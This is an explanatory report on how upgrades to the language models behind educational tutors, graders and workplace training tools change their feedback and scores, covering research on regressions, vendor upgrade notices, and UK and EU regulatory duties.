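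Language models have made such messages much cheaper to write. Worden and Heffernan work with ASSISTments, an online platform for school mathematics. Experienced educators helped refine the prompts, a model wrote the feedback, and an LLM judge checked it, along with limited human review. ASSISTments then stored the text in its database. The cost was about 5 cents per item. At that price, 1,100 messages would cost $55, so human review is probably the main expense.

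In one randomised trial, students who received this feedback were 16 per cent more likely to correct their answer than students who received none, and 7 per cent more likely to succeed on the next problem. Across the trials of stored content, Worden and Heffernan found no reliable difference between text written by a model and text written by teachers. Stored feedback can therefore help students, but the trials did not compare it with live feedback from a model.

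Stored feedback needs review because a mistake reaches every student who triggers the message. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) asked ChatGPT for worked solutions to algebra and statistics problems. Reviewers checked the answer, the working and the language, and found faults in the solutions to 32 per cent of the problems. The researchers then generated ten solutions per problem and kept the most common answer, which cut the failure rate to nearly zero in algebra and 13 per cent in statistics. This technique suits stored feedback because nobody is waiting while the model produces ten versions. The study used a ChatGPT version from December 2022. Current models make far fewer mathematical errors, but reviewers still have to check whether a hint gives too much away.

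Pardos and Bhandari also tested the solutions that passed review on 274 adults recruited online. Those who saw ChatGPT's solutions learned significantly more than those who got no help, and the difference between ChatGPT's help and help written by human tutors was not significant. The final test came soon after the practice and repeated the opening test's three questions, so it is weak evidence of lasting learning.

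The most direct comparison of stored and live feedback comes from VitalSource, an online textbook provider. In *LLM Feedback Isn’t Automatically Better*, Johnson, Dittel and colleagues studied questions that ask students to fill in a missing word in a sentence from their textbook. In spring 2026, VitalSource randomly gave each wrong first answer either stored feedback or live feedback from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The stored feedback came from fixed rules and usually showed another sentence from the book with the same word missing. GPT-4.1 nano explained why the student's answer didn't fit.

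| After a wrong first answer | Stored feedback | Live feedback | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's next action is a correct answer | 16.9% | 16.5% | −0.4 points (−1.3 to 0.4) |
| Student's next action is to reveal the answer | 64.3% | 61.0% | −3.3 points (−4.4 to −2.2) |

Live feedback kept slightly more students trying but did not lead more of them to the right answer. The comparison covered 33,834 attempts, enough to rule out all but a very small increase in correct answers from live feedback. Johnson and colleagues conclude from a further analysis that the stored sentences did better than the live explanations. That evidence is weaker because the type of stored feedback depended on the question rather than random assignment. A stronger model might also have written better explanations.

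The software rejected any live reply that contained the missing word and showed stored feedback instead. The published estimates imply that live feedback reached students in only about six out of ten cases. A new model might use the missing word more or less often, which would change how many students saw live feedback. It would not affect the students assigned to stored feedback.

### Where stored feedback runs out

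Stored feedback suits fill-in-the-blank questions unusually well, because each question has one known answer. Worden and Heffernan consider it infeasible when students write one to three sentences of their own. Conversations are harder still, because if a student could reply in ten different ways at each turn, a tutor would need 10⁴ = 10,000 prepared replies by the fourth turn.

Without a live model, students may get no feedback on short written answers. Students had submitted 50 million such answers on ASSISTments, but only about 2 per cent received any feedback, often two or three days later. ASSISTments therefore tried live feedback with 322 students, using GPT-4o and a model fine-tuned on teachers' comments. Only emotionally supportive feedback helped consistently. Other styles did little, or harmed learning by giving away too much.

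In 2026, ASSISTments planned to give about 500 teachers' classes live feedback on written answers throughout the 2026–27 school year. If it uses GPT-4o again, it will have to change models partway through, because OpenAI retires the remaining GPT-4o snapshots in January 2027.

Some tools limit how much an upgrade can change by having the model choose among prepared texts. *An Educator-Guided LLM Pedagogical Agent for Scaffolded Feedback in Conceptual Database Design* (2026) describes a tutor that gives help in three stages. First, the model chooses up to three questions from a list written by educators, and it can't alter them. If the student asks for more help, the tutor fills in a question template with details of the student's design. The model writes its own explanation only at the third stage. A new model could choose a less useful question at the first stage, but it couldn't reveal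 the correction. The first stage is also easy to test because the developer only has to compare the questions that the old and new models choose. Khan Academy's Math Agent similarly protects its calculations by leaving the algebra to SymPy.

Staff can review the model's comments on longer writing before students see them, as in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), a randomised trial in a large undergraduate course. They would probably notice if a new model's comments were much harsher, although they would have more comments to delete.

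### What an average can hide

When a tool can't avoid a new model, its average score doesn't show which items got worse. A *negative flip* is an item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose a team tests both models on 100 questions. The old model answers 80 correctly and the new one 85:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 75 | 5 |
| Old model wrong | 10 | 10 |

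The old model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. The new model corrects ten of the old model's wrong answers but gets five questions wrong that it got right, so accuracy rises by five points. The negative flip rate is 5 per cent of all questions, or 5 / 80 = 6.25 per cent of those the old model got right. Researchers use both definitions, so readers have to check which one a figure is based on.

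The number of flips can't be worked out from the two accuracy scores alone. A new model could also reach 85 by fixing all 20 of the old model's mistakes but failing 15 questions the old model got right. A teacher who had built lessons around those 15 questions would be right to say the tool had got worse.

Random variation also produces flips. If an unchanged model gets a question right nine times in ten, it has a 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 per cent chance of being right on one run and wrong on the next, so here too the team should run the old model twice.

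Yu and colleagues counted flips, which they call regressions, across many recent updates. These are some of their results for the prompt that asked for a grade directly:

| Change of model | Average accuracy | Regressions, share of all grades | Share of the old model's correct grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 48% to 49% | 2.3% | about 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | 43% to 50% | 4.8% | about 11% |
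| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 23% to 38% | 6.7% | about 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 59% to 46% | 22.6% | about 38% |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 58% to 37% | 28.0% | about 48% |

Yu and colleagues describe their rates as shares of the old model's correct grades, but the figures are consistent only as shares of all grades. Moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 loses 6.7 per cent in correct grades, and moving back loses 21.8 per cent. If both are shares of all grades, the 15.1-point difference should equal the gain in accuracy, and it very nearly does. The last column therefore divides each rate by the old model's average accuracy. On this reading, the move to Qwen 3 reversed more than a third of the grades Qwen 2.5 had got right.

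Chance probably explains little of this. Yu and colleagues used the lowest temperature, and when they ran each Gemini Flash model three times, overall accuracy barely changed. They did not repeat the runs for the other model families. Individual grades can also change in both directions while the average stays the same, so the smallest rates in the table are the least certain.

A detailed rubric didn't reliably prevent regressions. The prompt with a list of questions raised the regression rate from 4.8 to 11.5 per cent in the move from Gemini 2.5 to 3.5 Flash, but lowered it from 28.0 to 11.5 per cent in the move to GPT-5 mini. Yu and colleagues suspect that a small change at one step of a rubric can alter the final grade, but that explicit rules limit the damage when a model changes a lot.

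They also had Gemini 3.8 Flash classify the regressions within its own family. With the rubric, it attributed a third of them to overly strict grading. In another 18 per cent, the new model assessed the passage correctly but then gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning. An essay grader with the same fault would return a sensible comment with the wrong mark.

### Training the new model to agree with the old

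In *MUSCLE*, Apple researchers Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) try to reduce negative flips during training. They assume that a developer has adapted an open-weight model to a particular task by training an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights. When a new version of the model comes out, the developer has to train a new adapter, and the newly adapted model makes some mistakes that the old one didn't.

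MUSCLE trains the new adapter a second time, comparing its predictions with those of both adapted models. The training text supplies the correct next token at each step. If the model in training already predicts that token, the method moves its probabilities closer to the new model's. If it predicts the wrong token, the method moves them closer to the old model's, since the old model may have got that one right. For each token, the training minimises

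*m* × KL(old, trained) + (1 − *m*) × KL(new, trained),

where *m* is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is 0 when they are identical.

Suppose the training text says "7 + 5 = 12" and the new model predicts 13 during training. If the old model gave 12 a high probability, copying it will help correct the mistake. If the old model also predicted 13, the new model will tend to keep the error. Echterhoff and colleagues see some value even in keeping an error, because users learn to work around a model's usual mistakes. For example, a teacher who has warned a class about one error would prefer that the new model not make a different one.

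The best result came from upgrading Llama 1 to Llama 2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible way to continue a text. MUSCLE cut the negative flip rate, measured over all items, from 10.27 to 6.10 per cent, a reduction of about 41 per cent. It also raised accuracy from 72.9 to 79.5 per cent, and a model that makes fewer mistakes will usually have fewer negative flips. Without MUSCLE, negative flips made up 38 per cent of the new model's errors. If that share had stayed the same, the higher accuracy alone would have lowered the flip rate to about 7.8 per cent, accounting for more than half of the improvement.

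On school mathematics, which is closer to what a tutor does, the reduction in flips was smaller, at 29 per cent for one update and about 11, 9 and 2 per cent for the others. In the last case, the old model had solved only 3 per cent of the problems, and copying it lowered the new model's accuracy by 3 points. On HellaSwag, one update produced slightly more flips with MUSCLE than without it. Echterhoff and colleagues left out updates that change how the model splits text into tokens, such as Llama 2 to Llama 3, because the method has to compare probabilities token by token.

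A team that rents its model can't apply MUSCLE itself, because the method needs the old and new models' probabilities for every possible next token and trains extra weights inside the new model. Providers that offer fine-tuning usually accept only sample conversations, as OpenAI did for CS50. A team could fine-tune a new model on good replies saved from the old one, but those replies don't include the probabilities that MUSCLE uses. The provider could apply the method, but it would need a separate adapter for each customer's task.

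### Predicting which items will regress

If a team could tell which questions a new model was likely to get wrong, it could send only those to a person or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs of such errors in August 2026. They tested six updates of open-weight models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. The possible signs included the new model's confidence in its answer and how much its probabilities differed from the old model's.

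Confidence was the most useful sign for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while differences between the two models' probabilities helped more often with programming and harder mathematics. Combining several signs rarely did better than using the best one alone.

The predictions were also much weaker under realistic conditions. On a large multiple-choice test, Sheng and Lu first considered only questions that the old model had answered correctly. When these were ranked by low confidence, a question that regressed came above one that didn't 82 to 85 per cent of the time. A live tool lacks information about which of the old model's answers would have been right, and when Sheng and Lu included every question, the figure fell to between 59 and 63 per cent, where 50 is no better than chance. Confidence is also low on questions that both versions get wrong, which are not regressions.

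Sheng and Lu then simulated sending the riskiest 10 per cent of questions to the old model. This can backfire, because the old model gets some of them wrong that the new one would have got right. Of the three cases they highlight, only one showed a clear gain, of 1.8 percentage points, or about three of 164 programming problems. They also chose the warning sign after seeing the results. The approach is harder for a tool that rents its model, because closed services don't expose most of these signs and eventually withdraw the old model.

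Such a team can still find negative flips by running its saved questions through both models before the old one shuts down. In the example with 100 questions, it would find the five whose answers got worse. If students see exactly those questions in the tool, a teacher can check the old model's replies and store them as fixed feedback, while the new model handles everything else. This doesn't help with questions that students write themselves, since the next student will word the question differently.

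## Announcing upgrades to schools and learners

Most teachers and workplace trainers cannot compare two models themselves, so they depend on their tool's developer to tell them what an upgrade will change and when. ELB Learning, a training software company, has published a fairly detailed notice about an upgrade to Roleplay, a product in which employees practise work conversations with AI characters and receive a score.

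Roleplay's AI plays the character, gives hints during the conversation, and writes the feedback and gives the score afterwards. It also helps trainers write the scenarios, which ELB calls Environments. One upgrade can therefore make the exercise harder and the marking stricter.

### Roleplay's December upgrade

According to ELB Learning's *Roleplay's AI Model Versions*, Environments on the January 2026 AI version will move to the September 2026 version on 8 December 2026. The January version retires on 14 January 2027. The September version retires on 1 April 2027, and ELB will upgrade every Environment again before then.

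The company tells customers to expect these changes:

- Characters who are supposed to push back do so, and they stay in character until the conversation ends.
- Feedback cites what was actually said and credits the right speaker.
- Full credit is harder to earn, so the same performance may get partial credit.
- Trainers get more specific drafts when they use the AI to write an Environment.

In ELB's own tests, feedback that credited the learner with the character's words fell from about 1 in 28 pieces to "effectively none". At the old rate, a learner who received ten pieces of feedback had a chance of

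1 − (27/28)¹⁰ ≈ 30 per cent

of getting at least one with this mistake. ELB doesn't report how many pieces it checked. If it checked 100 from the new version and found no mistakes, the true rate could still be almost 3 per cent, not far below the old 3.6.

The month names let a customer record which version produced a score. They don't identify the underlying model, so the customer can't look up its retirement date or test it separately. Roleplay's January version may run on GPT-4.1 or one of the remaining GPT-4o snapshots, because OpenAI's notice for those models also runs out in mid-January. The timing could be a coincidence, though.

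### A class that crosses the date

Suppose a Roleplay exercise has five goals worth 20 points each, with half marks for a goal partly met, and the employer has set a pass mark of 80. On 7 December, a learner passes with 90 after getting full marks on four goals and half marks on the fifth. On 9 December, a colleague performs equally well but fails with 70, because the new version gives full marks on only two goals and half marks on the other three.

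ELB upgrades each Environment in place, which keeps its assignments, links, session history and past scores, so nobody loses access in the middle of a course. It also means two learners can take what looks like the same test under different conditions. The notice is written for customers, so learners may not hear about the change unless the employer tells them.

Customers can ask ELB to upgrade an Environment earlier or later than 8 December, which is probably the most useful choice it offers them. A class that finishes before Christmas can stay on the old version throughout, and a class that hasn't started can begin on the new one. But the latest date is 14 January, so customers can delay the upgrade by at most 37 days. A course that runs from November to February will change versions partway through unless the customer moved it to the new version at the start.

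An employer with such a course could at least hold all scored sessions before the upgrade date or all of them after it. Everyone would then face the same characters and marking in the scored session, even if they had practised with milder characters. The problem will soon return with the next upgrade, because an Environment that moves on 14 January has at most 77 days before the September version retires, and many training programmes last longer than that.

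ELB won't regrade old sessions. This protects people who have already passed, whose employers may have acted on the result. Regrading also wouldn't put earlier and later learners on equal terms, because the earlier learners talked to easier characters. The policy is harder to defend where an old score was wrong. ELB reports the misattribution in feedback but doesn't say whether it also affected scores. If the old version gave a learner credit for the character's words, that score will stand. An employer who uses old scores to decide promotions should have someone read the conversations behind them.

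ELB warns that scores can drop even though the learners haven't changed, and advises customers to treat 8 December as a break in the trend. This is good advice, because a manager who ignored it might conclude that the winter intake was weaker or that a new trainer was doing badly. ELB also suggests comparing results goal by goal instead of by overall score. That would show where marks have fallen, but the AI now marks each goal more strictly too, so the scores for each goal have the same break.

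### What a score conversion would take

ELB doesn't say how far scores are likely to fall or how to convert an old score into a new one. An essay-grading company could estimate both with an anchor set. For Roleplay, re-scoring old conversations would measure only part of the change, because those conversations were with the milder characters.

ELB could measure the two parts separately while it still has both versions:

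1. It re-scores a set of saved conversations with both versions. The average difference is the effect of the stricter marking.
2. It randomly assigns new learners to the two versions. The average difference is the combined effect of the marking and the characters.

If marks fall by 7 points in the first comparison and 12 in the second, the tougher characters account for roughly the other 5.

A customer who has postponed the upgrade could run the second comparison without ELB's help. Duplicating an Environment always creates the copy on the current version, so the trainer would have the January original and a September copy side by side. With 30 learners on each, and scores that typically vary by 15 points between learners, the standard error of the difference would be

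15 × √(1/30 + 1/30) ≈ 3.9 points,

giving a margin of about 8 points either way. That is enough to notice a fall of 20 points but too imprecise for a conversion table. ELB has many customers' sessions to draw on and could do much better.

Until a figure is published, an employer could provisionally lower the pass mark for a class that is partway through its course when the upgrade happens, or let anyone who narrowly fails after the upgrade ask for a human review. Some employers may want the harder standard because real customers also push back, and they can still introduce it at the start of a course.

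### A public record that names the model

Unlike ELB, Oak National Academy, which publishes free lessons for schools in England, discloses which model its assistant uses. The assistant, Aila, helps teachers write lesson plans, quizzes and slides. Oak's *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)*, a record on the UK government's website, names the model as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and lists the smaller Cohere model that ranks similar lessons.

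| | ELB on Roleplay | Oak's record for Aila |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | Not named | A dated GPT-4o snapshot |
| Date of the next change | 8 December 2026, then another upgrade before 1 April 2027 | None |
| Expected effects on users | Tougher characters and stricter marking | None |
| Testing | One result from the company's own tests | LLM judges based on Oak's teaching rubric, refined with teachers' feedback |

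Oak's description of its testing is more informative than ELB's. The judges compare Aila's model with others so that Oak can switch if another performs better, and they check that changes to Aila haven't made other things worse.

However, Oak published the record on 17 December 2024 and had listed no updates to it by June 2026. In it, Oak describes the GPT-4o snapshot as the "current" one and says it will keep reviewing its choice of model. A reader can't tell whether Oak has kept the same model or changed it without updating the record. Either way, the record will be wrong once OpenAI retires the remaining GPT-4o snapshots in January 2027, unless Oak revises it.

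Oak's more recent guidance for schools, *Choosing AI for your school?* (Urquhart, 2026), tells schools that models evolve and that Oak will be transparent about how it designs and governs its tools, but it does not name a model. A programmer might find a more recent model name in Aila's public code, but a teacher is unlikely to look there.

Keeping such a record current should be fairly easy. A public page could automatically show the model's name and the date it last changed, both taken from the tool's settings. Someone would still have to explain how the new model behaves differently, which is the information teachers need most.

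### What England expects of suppliers

The UK Department for Education's standards for suppliers of generative AI to schools and colleges in England are guidance rather than law. The January 2026 version of the department's *Generative AI* tells suppliers to "sufficiently test new versions or models of the product" for safety before release. Moving a tutor to another language model creates a new version, so this instruction should apply even if the supplier's code stays the same.

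The department accepts that some standards have to be met further up the supply chain, but it makes the supplier dealing with the school responsible for assuring that they are, even if another company trained the model. It doesn't explain what this means when a model changes under the same name. The supplier then has no release to test beforehand, but the department still expects products to perform consistently as intended, which is hard to ensure without some monitoring.

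For tutors, the standards cover teaching as well as harmful content. A learner-facing tool should start with hints or partial steps, ask the learner to try something first, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. It should also avoid flattery. Several regressions described earlier, such as giving a beginner the corrected line of code, would breach these expectations.

Developers can turn these expectations into test cases, but they may have trouble obtaining real student work. The department expects learner-facing products to record prompts and responses, but it also expects suppliers not to collect, store or share learners' work for commercial purposes, including product improvement, without the copyright owner's permission. A parent or guardian can give that permission for a child under 18. A company may therefore hold thousands of pupils' essays and still need permission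 to put a hundred of them in an anchor set. Asking for permission before an upgrade is due would be sensible.

The standards don't explicitly require suppliers to tell schools when they change models. Suppliers should review a product's intended purpose when they modify it and indicate any change in its use cases, but an upgrade that makes an essay grader stricter doesn't change its use case. In April 2026, a member of parliament asked whether the government was ensuring that platforms disclose AI features to schools and parents before primary pupils get them. The minister Olivia Bailey referred to the same standards in her reply, according to Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education* (2026).

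They apply to Aila, because the testing requirement covers tools for teachers as well as learners. They don't apply in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, or to a company that uses Roleplay to train its own staff.

### Which tools count as high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets binding rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including some used in education and employment. The rules also cover companies outside the EU that sell such systems there. The high-risk rules for education do not apply yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explain. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight.

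Whether an educational tool is high-risk depends mainly on what happens to its output. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) distinguish summative assessment, which counts towards a grade or qualification, from formative assessment, which helps students improve while they are learning. This is how the draft treats some common uses:

| Use | High-risk? |
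|---|---|
| Grading essays or quizzes that count towards a final mark | Yes |
| Writing end-of-unit reports that a teacher uses to decide final grades | Yes |
| Recommending which course level a student should enter | Yes |
| Giving hints and feedback during practice | No |
| Correcting a learner's language in an app they chose themselves, with no recognised certificate | No |
| Averaging marks that already exist | No, because the task is narrow and procedural |
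| Scoring workplace training when the score affects appraisal or promotion | Yes, under the employment rules |

On this reading, tutors such as the CS50 Duck and Khanmigo fall outside the high-risk rules as long as they only support practice. So does a lesson planner like Aila. A tutor could fall under those rules if a school started using the tutor's progress reports to set grades, even if the software didn't change.

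Roleplay may or may not be high-risk, depending on how an employer uses it. Optional training that doesn't affect anyone's job isn't automatically high-risk. If an employer requires a Roleplay score for promotion, the stricter marking after 8 December is the kind of change the rules are meant to cover, although they won't apply for another year. An employer that uses a tool for a high-risk purpose its developer never intended can also take on the developer's legal duties.

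In some cases, it is unclear whether an upgrade should be announced. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a university whose staff use a general-purpose chatbot to write exam questions and sample answers, then mark students' work by hand against those answers. The chatbot is never given students' work, but an upgrade could still change the marks if the new model writes different sample answers.

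The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and their examples may change. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026, after a consultation that closed in July.

### When a new model means a new assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, a developer must carry out a *conformity assessment*, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, documentation and human oversight. The developer must repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the developer did not foresee or plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

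Replacing the model underlying an essay grader doesn't change the grader's purpose, so the legal question is whether the change affects compliance and, if so, whether the developer had planned for it. In a paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, Schnurr considers a company that switches its recruitment tool to a newer model, significantly changing the tool's accuracy. He concludes that the answer depends on what the first assessment anticipated. He treats the case as unsettled, and in June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidance on it.

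A developer therefore has good reason to describe future upgrades in the first assessment. Suppose an essay-grading company commits to scoring 100 anchor essays with both the old and new models, and to accepting the new one only if the average score moves by no more than 20 points out of 1,000. Only one of the five upgrades in Sunkavalli's audit would pass. The company could plan to calibrate a new model's scores and test again. It would also need to limit how much the essays' ranking could change.

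Such a plan may not be enough. The Act has a specific exception for systems that continue to learn after release, if the developer has set out the changes in advance. A model trained and substituted by another company is different, so the developer would probably have to rely on the general definition, which excludes planned changes. A plan broad enough to allow any future model would also defeat the purpose of the assessment. If a new assessment is necessary, the developer may not have to repeat every test. Schnurr points to general EU product guidance, which doesn't require companies to retest aspects that a modification leaves unaffected.

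The Act as adopted in 2024 exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, until their design changes significantly. If a new underlying model counts as such a change, a grader launched before December 2027 could become subject to the rules at its next upgrade. The retirement of its current model may force that upgrade within months.

Assessing each tool separately can miss the effects one tool has on another. In Schnurr's example, a hospital updates software that estimates patients' risk before surgery, and a separate alarm system that uses those estimates starts to perform worse. A school could have the same problem if its placement software used scores from an essay grader. After an upgrade like the one from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, the placement software would send more students to remedial classes, even though nobody had changed the placement software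 itself.

The Act may also restrict how developers compare models. Its exemption for research and testing before release doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, for which high-risk systems have a separate, regulated route. A company that wants to assign real exam essays at random to two grading models, as Khan Academy does with tutoring conversations, might have to use this route. Re-scoring old essays whose marks no longer matter would probably raise fewer problems.

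### Monitoring and notice after release

Article 72 of the Act will require developers of high-risk systems to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how the systems perform for as long as they are in use. The Act largely leaves the choice of method to the developer, and regularly re-scoring an anchor set would fit this duty well. A plan that tracked only complaints or average satisfaction could easily miss a change in severity.

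Schools and employers will also get some information, because Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe any changes the developer planned at the first assessment. A school buying a grader could then learn that the underlying model will change and what limits the developer has set. Article 26 requires an organisation to tell people if it uses certain high-risk systems to make, or help make, decisions about them.

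A student would therefore learn that an AI system is helping to grade their essay. These articles don't require anyone to tell the student that the model changed between two essays, or that the new model marks more strictly. A school that wants such a notice should ask for it in its contract, along with the underlying model's name, the date of each change and the average difference between the old and new models' scores on the same work.
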